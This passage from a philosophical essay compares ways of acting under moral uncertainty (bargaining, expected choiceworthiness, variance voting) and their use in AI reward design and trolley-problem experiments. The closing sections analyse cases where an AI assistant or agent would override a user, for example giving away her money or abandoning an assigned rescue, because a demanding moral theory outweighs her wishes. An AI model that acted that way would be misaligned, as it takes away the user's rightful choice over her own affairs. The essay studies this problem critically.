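| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Lottery between the two shafts | 15 | 7.5 |

Both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to the lottery, so they agree on it in advance. (If a giraffe's life has the same value on both views, MEC also favors blocking neither shaft. That option averages 13.5, while saving the canaries averages 12.5.)

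If no deal is possible, the draw takes place. Someone with 10 percent credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then have a 10 percent chance of having to push him. One of Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if there will be a draw, but the agent does whatever is most likely to win it, so she doesn't push him.

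The second version would probably protect the bystander's permission. If she has 0.8 credence in common sense, its representative holds 80 percent of the tickets and is indifferent between saving her legs and giving them up. Whichever option the representative backs wins, so she may do either. But she would lose this freedom once her credence in the demanding theory passed 50 percent, however many people were on the track. With 51 percent credence in common sense, she could refuse to save a million people, if common sense permitted that, but with 49 percent she would have to save five. Expected Balance of Reasons handles this better, because the confidence in common sense she needs before she may refuse rises with the number of people in danger.

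### How much to settle at once

The result of a bargain can depend on how many decisions it covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common sense.

| | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
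|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

The theories disagree about both questions. If Jenny settles them separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin each time, which gives an average score of 0 on both theories. If she settles them together, she follows each theory on the question it ranks as more important. She lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories.

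Newberry and Ord admit that a moral parliament that takes decisions one at a time can end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Its choices can also go in a circle, as those of My Favorite Option can. A single session covering the agent's whole life would avoid these problems, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament.

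Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any limit on what a bargain covers, short of a whole life, is arbitrary, whereas MEC gives the same answer whether separable questions are decided together or one at a time. Partly for this reason, their 2019 paper tentatively ranks bargaining below at least one version of MEC. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that the 2024 version is more favorable to bargaining and finds neither approach clearly better. They propose that a bargain should cover every plan the agent can decide on at the time. On this view, Jenny should decide both questions at once, because she easily can.

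This seems reasonable for Jenny, but it could leave George without his car. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that the Singerian representative has nothing to offer the common-sense one, but that is true only if the car is all they have to discuss. Suppose George also has to decide whether to push the man in front of the trolley, and he can settle both questions together. The Singerian representative can offer its 10 percent of the tickets in the trolley decision in exchange for the other 90 units of his savings. The common-sense representative doesn't care how George spends that money, and the trade removes a 10 percent chance of what it regards as a grave wrong. Both representatives gain, so George has to donate all 100 units. Under the second version of the rule, he would never have pushed the man anyway, so he loses the car and gets nothing in return.

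## AI systems that weigh several moral theories

The designer of an AI system has to choose a decision rule in advance and write it in code. In 2017, Bogosian proposed that designers make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Ecoffet and Lehman describe this as the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI but note that it contained no concrete algorithms or experiments. They supplied both, starting with MEC.

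### MEC as a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total reward. To build an agent that follows MEC, the designer makes the reward a credence-weighted sum:

R(s, a, s′) = P(T₁) × C₁(s, a, s′) + … + P(Tₙ) × Cₙ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the agent's current situation, a is its action and s′ is the situation that results.

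Philosophers usually apply MEC to whole options, such as donating $500. A robot chooses among much smaller actions, such as moving one square to the left, and each action affects the choices it will face later. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore also calculate Q for each theory and action, which is the expected total choiceworthiness, according to that theory, if the agent takes the action now and then continues with its actual policy.

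Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change what an agent learns, even though adding a million to both of the family theory's scores made no difference to the lottery winner's choice. Suppose an agent has 0.9 credence in a permissive theory that gives 1 point for every permissible step. The agent gains 0.9 points by taking one more harmless step before it finishes its task, so it learns to delay finishing. To keep the theory neutral, the designer has to score permissible steps at zero, and the agent then learns whatever the other theories reward.

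A tie in expected choiceworthiness doesn't give such an agent any freedom either. The program still has to pick one action, and many programming libraries return the first on the list. If a particular person is supposed to make the choice, the designer has to add an instruction to ask them.

### Where the credences come from

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. They train each agent with many different credences, so the designer can change them later without retraining. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki's *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) based its credences on the opinions of philosophers. It gave equal weight to three language models, one each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. In the survey it cites, 32 percent of philosophers favored consequentialism, 31 percent deontology and 37 percent virtue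 ethics. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) instead uses the moral differences within a society, sorting them into a few classes with distinct preferences.

A designer who thinks a theory has a 10 percent chance of being true has a credence in the ordinary sense. It is less clear how an AI should use the fact that 10 percent of people accept the theory. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two approaches. When two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, the AI can treat their opinions as evidence. When one friend wants to go skiing and the other wants to go snorkeling, there is no truth to find, so the AI should look for a fair compromise. Robinson argues that moral disagreement might call for either approach, even if there are moral facts.

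If the AI treats popular support for a moral theory as evidence that the theory is correct, the arguments about swamping stay much the same. That evidence may be poor, however. Robinson points out that a popular vote might be no better at finding the correct moral theory than at finding the correct theory of physics.

If the AI is looking for a fair compromise, the main argument for MEC, that it guards against mistakes, no longer applies. Jill prescribed the safe drug because either of the others might have killed her patient. But 10 percent support doesn't give a moral view a 10 percent chance of being true, so an AI that lets such a view determine its choice isn't insuring anyone against a mistake. Tarsney's argument that the possibly required act is the safe choice fails for the same reason.

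The AI also can't fairly treat supporters of a permissive theory as if they had no view about what it should do. People who think donating is optional usually think that the owner of the money should decide, so an AI misrepresents their view if it records it as equal scores for donating and not donating.

Weighting theories by popular support also makes it hard for any theory to have zero weight. In a country of ten million people, a demanding theory with one believer gets a weight of one in ten million. Under MEC, that is enough to remove a permission everyone else accepts, if their theories score the acts equally.

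The fairness approach makes it easier to justify giving every theory an equal scale. Ecoffet and Lehman adopt a principle of Proportional Say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the size of its scores. Lockhart's comparison with an election supports this kind of principle better when the AI is counting people than when it is weighing evidence.

### Voting on trolley problems

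Ecoffet and Lehman tested their agents in grid worlds, which are simple simulated environments made up of squares. A trolley moves toward X people, where X varies from 1 to 10 during training. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns onto another track and hits one bystander instead. The scores are:

| | Switch: trolley hits 1 | Do nothing: trolley hits X |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
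| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Boosted deontology | −10 | 0 |

Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, whereas deontology counts only harm that the agent causes. Boosted deontology is the same view as deontology in different units, but MEC treats the two differently. Under MEC, an agent that is unsure between utilitarianism and deontology should switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 1/X, where X is the number of people on the main track. With the boosted scores, the threshold is 10/(X + 9). If five people are on the main track, the agent needs more than 20 percent credence in utilitarianism in the first case and more than about 71 percent in the second.

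When X is 1, the two actions score equally under utilitarianism, and Ecoffet and Lehman think deontology should then prevail at any credence above zero. This swamping by indifference seems right here because, under utilitarianism, the two deaths are equally bad and there is no value in leaving the agent free to choose.

Their first alternative to MEC is Nash voting, which is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory and differs from the Nash bargaining formula. A separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory and learns by competing with the others. Each network gets the same number of votes per episode and can cast them for or against any action at each step. The program multiplies each network's votes by the agent's credence in that network's theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

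Under this method, the stakes made no difference in the basic trolley problem. Each network learned to use its whole voting budget on the action its theory ranked highest, however slight the preference, so the theory with more than half of the credence won regardless of how many people were in danger. The stakes had some effect when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with a single budget. If few people were in danger in the first problem, the networks saved votes in case the second was worse.

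Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it toward two people or do nothing:

| | Push the man | Switch: trolley hits 2 | Do nothing: trolley hits X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

If ten people are on the main track, diverting the trolley is nearly as good as pushing the man under utilitarianism, and much better than pushing him under deontology. But apart from minor training errors, the agent always either pushed the man or did nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the networks without a fixed opponent, adding altered deontology only for this purpose. After this change, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley, which suggests that tactical voting had been part of the problem.

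Variance voting prevents such tactics by calculating the votes directly from the theories' Q values, normalized by variance. With this method, the agent compromised when its credences were fairly even, and it responded to the number of people in danger. It responded to the number because Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets, so the utilitarian vote for switching is weaker when two people are in danger than when ten are. Normalizing a single choice between two acts would instead give every theory that prefers one of them the same gap, however many people were in danger.

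Both methods face the problem that a theory may control one step but not the next. In another version, a guard protects the large man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push him. The lie is neutral under utilitarianism and a minor wrong under deontology. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard method, it often lied and then did not push the man. That is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. Q-learning had calculated the lie's value as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, but deontology outvoted it there. The agent almost never made this mistake once the training method accounted for what the combined policy would actually do next.

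These experiments are more useful for illustrating how the rules work than for measuring how reliable they are. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, and Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable policy. In the unstable cases, they chose the result they considered most representative.

### An indifferent theory in variance voting

The variance voting formula gives a wholly indifferent theory no influence at all. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

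V(a) = P(T₁) × [Q₁(a) − μ₁]/√(σ₁² + ε) + … + P(Tₙ) × [Qₙ(a) − μₙ]/√(σₙ² + ε)

For each theory, μ is the mean of its Q values for the actions available now, and σ² is its average variance across situations. The small constant ε, which is 0.000001 in the experiments, prevents division by zero. If a theory gives every action the same Q value, each Q equals μ and the theory's term is

P(T) × 0/√(0 + 0.000001) = 0

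This is true at any credence, and Ecoffet and Lehman say explicitly that such theories have no effect on the vote.

The constant has a useful side effect. Without it, any preference between two acts, however slight, would become a gap of 2 standard deviations if it were the same in every situation, and the gap would fall to 0 once the preference disappeared. With ε in the formula, the theory's influence fades gradually:

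| Gap between the two acts on the theory | Gap after normalization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 |

So a nearly indifferent theory no longer has full influence, but a permission still has none.

Averaging the variance over time also strengthens rare prohibitions. Suppose an agent makes 100 equally common choices between two acts, and no choice affects the others. A permissive theory is indifferent in 99 of them and forbids one act by 1 point in the remaining choice. Its average variance is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, so its standard deviation is 0.05 and the prohibition is worth 1/0.05 = 20 standard deviations. A demanding theory with a gap of 1 point in every choice has a gap of only 2 standard deviations in each. The prohibition therefore outweighs an opposing preference from the demanding theory even if the agent has only 10 percent credence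 in the permissive theory. The demanding theory still determines the other 99 choices, even if the agent has 99 percent credence in the permissive theory, because the permissive theory is indifferent in them.

In Takeshita and colleagues' system, a permission can also gain influence for a bad reason. They fine-tuned language models on a set of moral questions and normalized the results by standard deviation. The deontology model's score for an act is the probability it assigns to the act's being permissible. If it assigns 0.95 to one act and 0.90 to another, the first gets a higher score even though the model classifies both as permissible. Normalizing over only those two acts makes the difference 2 standard deviations. A slight difference in the model's confidence would then count as much as the difference in the utilitarian model's scores between saving a life and not saving it. Takeshita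 and colleagues mention that a threshold could give both acts the same label, but the permission would then have no influence again. They report that their combined system's judgments correlated to some extent with common-sense morality and were at least as appropriate as those of existing methods.

### An unused option that changes the result

Variance voting has another problem, which Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate by adding a "doomsday" button to the basic trolley problem:

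| | Switch: trolley hits 1 | Do nothing: trolley hits X | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last, and the agent never chooses it. But adding doomsday as an option made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would previously have switched.

A simplified calculation shows why. It treats the trolley problem as a single choice, with X equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10, including fractions. Adding the doomsday option makes utilitarianism's standard deviation about 54 times as large, but deontology's only about 9 times as large. Both theories' votes on the original two options weaken, but utilitarianism's weaken by a much larger factor.

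| People on the main track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch, without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

Lockhart's equal ranges produced the same kind of error when the lottery winner could burn her money. Removing any option that every theory ranks below another option would solve the problem here. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this wouldn't work in general, because a third theory that favored doomsday would bring the option back, even if the agent had very little credence in that theory. Nash voting avoids the problem in this example because the networks don't use votes against an option that has no chance of winning.

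A second doomsday example counts against lotteries, which some bargaining theories use when a choice can't be divided. An agent has 99.9 percent of its credence in theories that strongly oppose pressing the button and 0.1 percent in a theory that favors it. If a lottery decides which theory the agent follows, the agent has a 0.1 percent chance of pressing the button. A person might face such a choice once, but an AI could face it at every step. After 1,000 independent draws, it has about a 63 percent chance of having pressed the button. Holding a single draw before deployment would help, but many teams might deploy agents, and each would need its own draw.

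### Adjusting credences to the situation

The agents in these experiments use the same credences in every situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, think that an AI should adjust them to the situation. They interpret the credence in a theory as the share of a population that favors it, and worry that people express these preferences about simplified cases that leave out important details.

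The main example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin and another contains an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism favors saving the insulin, because many diabetics may die without it. But this verdict depends on a forecast about the blockade, which a small robot with little time may get wrong. Deontology favors saving the patient whatever happens to the blockade.

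The robot begins with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For each act and theory, Szabo and Modgil choose a number above 0 and up to 1 that represents how well the theory can judge that act in the circumstances. They give utilitarianism 0.1 for the left room and use 1 in every other case. In one of their two methods, the robot multiplies each credence by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the left room, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which become credences of about 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

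Szabo and Modgil suggest that supererogation can also be a reason to adjust credences. In their example, a simulated self-driving car in a tunnel must either kill three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger, and people judge that it should swerve. The real tunnel is wider, so the car can also slide along the wall, which might injure the passenger and would probably injure one pedestrian seriously. Swerving is still the best act under utilitarianism, but Szabo and Modgil argue that the new option makes it supererogatory, so the car should have less credence in the utilitarian verdict.

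A new option can plausibly turn a duty into an optional sacrifice. But lowering the credence in utilitarianism won't necessarily make the sacrifice optional under MEC. Szabo and Modgil don't allow an adjustment of zero, so some of that credence remains. If common sense scores both acts at zero, any remaining credence in utilitarianism is enough to require the swerve.

If common sense gives both acts some other score, the result depends on that score. Suppose the car has 0.5 credence in utilitarianism, on which swerving scores 10 and sliding scores 0, and 0.5 in common sense, on which both score L. The context multiplies the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, but only for swerving. After rescaling, the credences in utilitarianism and common sense are about 0.09 and 0.91 for swerving, and still 0.5 each for sliding.

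| | Total if L = 0 | Total if L = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.9 | −17.3 |
| Slide along the wall | 0 | −10 |

With different credences for different acts, the car should swerve if L is 0 and slide if L is −20, although common sense is indifferent between the acts in both cases. L would make no difference under ordinary MEC. Common sense therefore has some influence, but that influence depends on where the theory's zero lies, as with the median, and the car still isn't free to do either act.

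The same feature can make the agent reject an act that every theory ranks highest. In Szabo and Modgil's example, the robot divides its credence between act utilitarianism and a two-level theory that follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. The robot is now so limited that the context multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 whenever the theory has to calculate. Full credence applies only to the two-level theory's score for the right room, because that score comes from a rule about saving lives.

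| | Credence for left room | Score for left room | Credence for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favor the left room, but under MEC the robot goes to the right one. This violates the weak Pareto principle that if every theory ranks one act above another, the agent should too. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations are possible for a broad class of rules, including MEC with either of their adjustment methods.

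They don't regard this as a flaw, because they see it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses in the combined data. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. They say each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, so women's overall admission rate was lower.

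The comparison with Berkeley seems to support the opposite conclusion. Berkeley's combined figures misrepresented how departments treated women, and the separate figures were more informative. By analogy, the robot should trust the separate theories, which both favor the left room. The reversal also disappears if we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, which doesn't change its preferences. The totals are then 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. A safer way to allow for context would be to choose one set of adjusted credences for the whole decision, because MEC would then never reject an act that every theory preferred.

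### Whose permissions an AI should protect

Philosophers developed their defenses of permissions with human agents in mind, and applying them to AI mostly requires inference. Many of the defenses rely on the agent's own interests or rights. A bystander who could stop a trolley by sacrificing her legs may refuse because the legs are hers. If a robot with no interests could stop the trolley by wrecking its own legs, the only obvious reasons against it would be the cost to its owner and the loss of the robot's future usefulness. Those reasons could make the sacrifice a mistake, but they wouldn't give the robot a prerogative to refuse.

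If a robot has no interests of its own, there are no prudential reasons for Expanded MEC and Discretionary MEC to add, and no rights of the robot's own for Expected Balance of Reasons to count, though the latter could still count other reasons with justifying strength. It may not matter much if such a robot has no permission to do less than the best for its own sake. Robinson quotes a related argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sees little sense in building machines that follow moral rules when the consequences are very bad for humanity, at least without evidence that the machines are self-aware. If an AI did have interests, the case for prerogatives would have to be reconsidered.

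The people an AI works for do have prerogatives. Robinson describes a couple who disagree about whether they must give their vacation money to charity. An AI gives each view a probability of 0.5 and assumes that keeping the money would be very bad if they are obligated to donate, while donating would be only mildly bad if they aren't. Robinson says that under MEC, the AI might decide that they should donate "just to be safe." Counting self-interest as a reason to keep the money, as in MacAskill and colleagues' reply about demandingness, isn't enough to outweigh the reason to donate here.

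The result should depend on whether the couple have asked the AI for advice or put it in charge of their money. The $500 belongs to the woman, as Amanda's arm belongs to Amanda in Muñoz's example, so she may give it away, but her AI assistant may not do so without her consent. Because she is the one permitted to choose, the assistant is prohibited from choosing for her, and prohibitions do count under MEC.

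Suppose she has told the assistant to buy the television. The assistant has 0.9 credence in common sense, on which giving her money away against her wishes is worse by 10 points, and 0.1 in a demanding theory, on which it is better by 10. The balance in favor of donating is

(0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 10) = −8

So the assistant should buy the television unless its credence in the demanding theory exceeds 50 percent. A designer who scored the two acts equally because the woman may do either would wrongly give the assistant a permission that only she has. Even the right scores give her choice limited protection. If the stakes on the demanding theory were a hundred times as large, the balance would be 100 − 9 = 91, and the assistant should override her.

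*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) studies a similar conflict in search and rescue. A user tells an agent which victim to save, and this normally commits the agent to that rescue, but on the way it may find other people whose rescue would do more good. The paper compares an amoral design with four that handle such conflicts in different ways. It treats responding to the user, keeping existing commitments, doing more good and obeying prohibitions as separate aims, which makes it easier to see when an agent is overriding its user.

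Another design separates obligations from preferences. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a program that works out the agent's obligations from its reasons and builds a "moral shield," the set of actions that meet all those obligations. An agent could then choose from that set according to its user's wishes, without a moral theory to rank the permitted acts. This would protect the woman's choice if the designer knew what the obligations were. But if the designer included every obligation from every credible theory, the set could become very small, and the strictest theories would again determine much of what the agent did.

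Researchers have tried to program other alternatives to MEC. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* uses Sven-Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, in which the agent considers how a decision would look afterwards. The paper tests this method on a case about stealing insulin for someone who needs it. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler describe a moral parliament with AI models as delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Unlike an agent that only adds up scores for the available acts, a delegate could at least propose leaving a decision to the user.

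Advice is harder to protect from swamping than action is. If the woman asks the assistant whether she must donate the $500, it doesn't need her consent to answer, so no prohibition counts against saying yes. An assistant that used plain MEC would tell her to donate even if it was 99 percent sure she was free to keep the money. It would be more helpful to tell her that the donation is probably optional and explain why some people disagree.

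Because the same advice could reach millions of people, it matters who chooses the theories and credences. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether experts or the people affected should decide an AI's norms. They think the more promising argument for a democratic approach is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion, but this argument requires showing that an AI's norms can coerce its users. An assistant that refuses to buy a television hardly coerces someone who can easily buy it herself. A refusal could be coercive if one company's AI handled everyone's purchases, and Steingrüber and Baum recommend safeguards against AI monopolies. A democratic procedure is also supposed to justify the norms by giving everyone a say. That justification seems weak if 90 percent of people say a choice should be free and the formula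 counts their answer as zero.

When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it wanted Claude to show skill and judgment in real decisions, "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement." Judgment could leave room for a user's freedom without first turning that freedom into a score, but it is harder to check than a formula. To test whether a model respects permissions, researchers would have to give it cases like the $500 donation and see whether slight doubts about a permission lead it to tell people what they must do.
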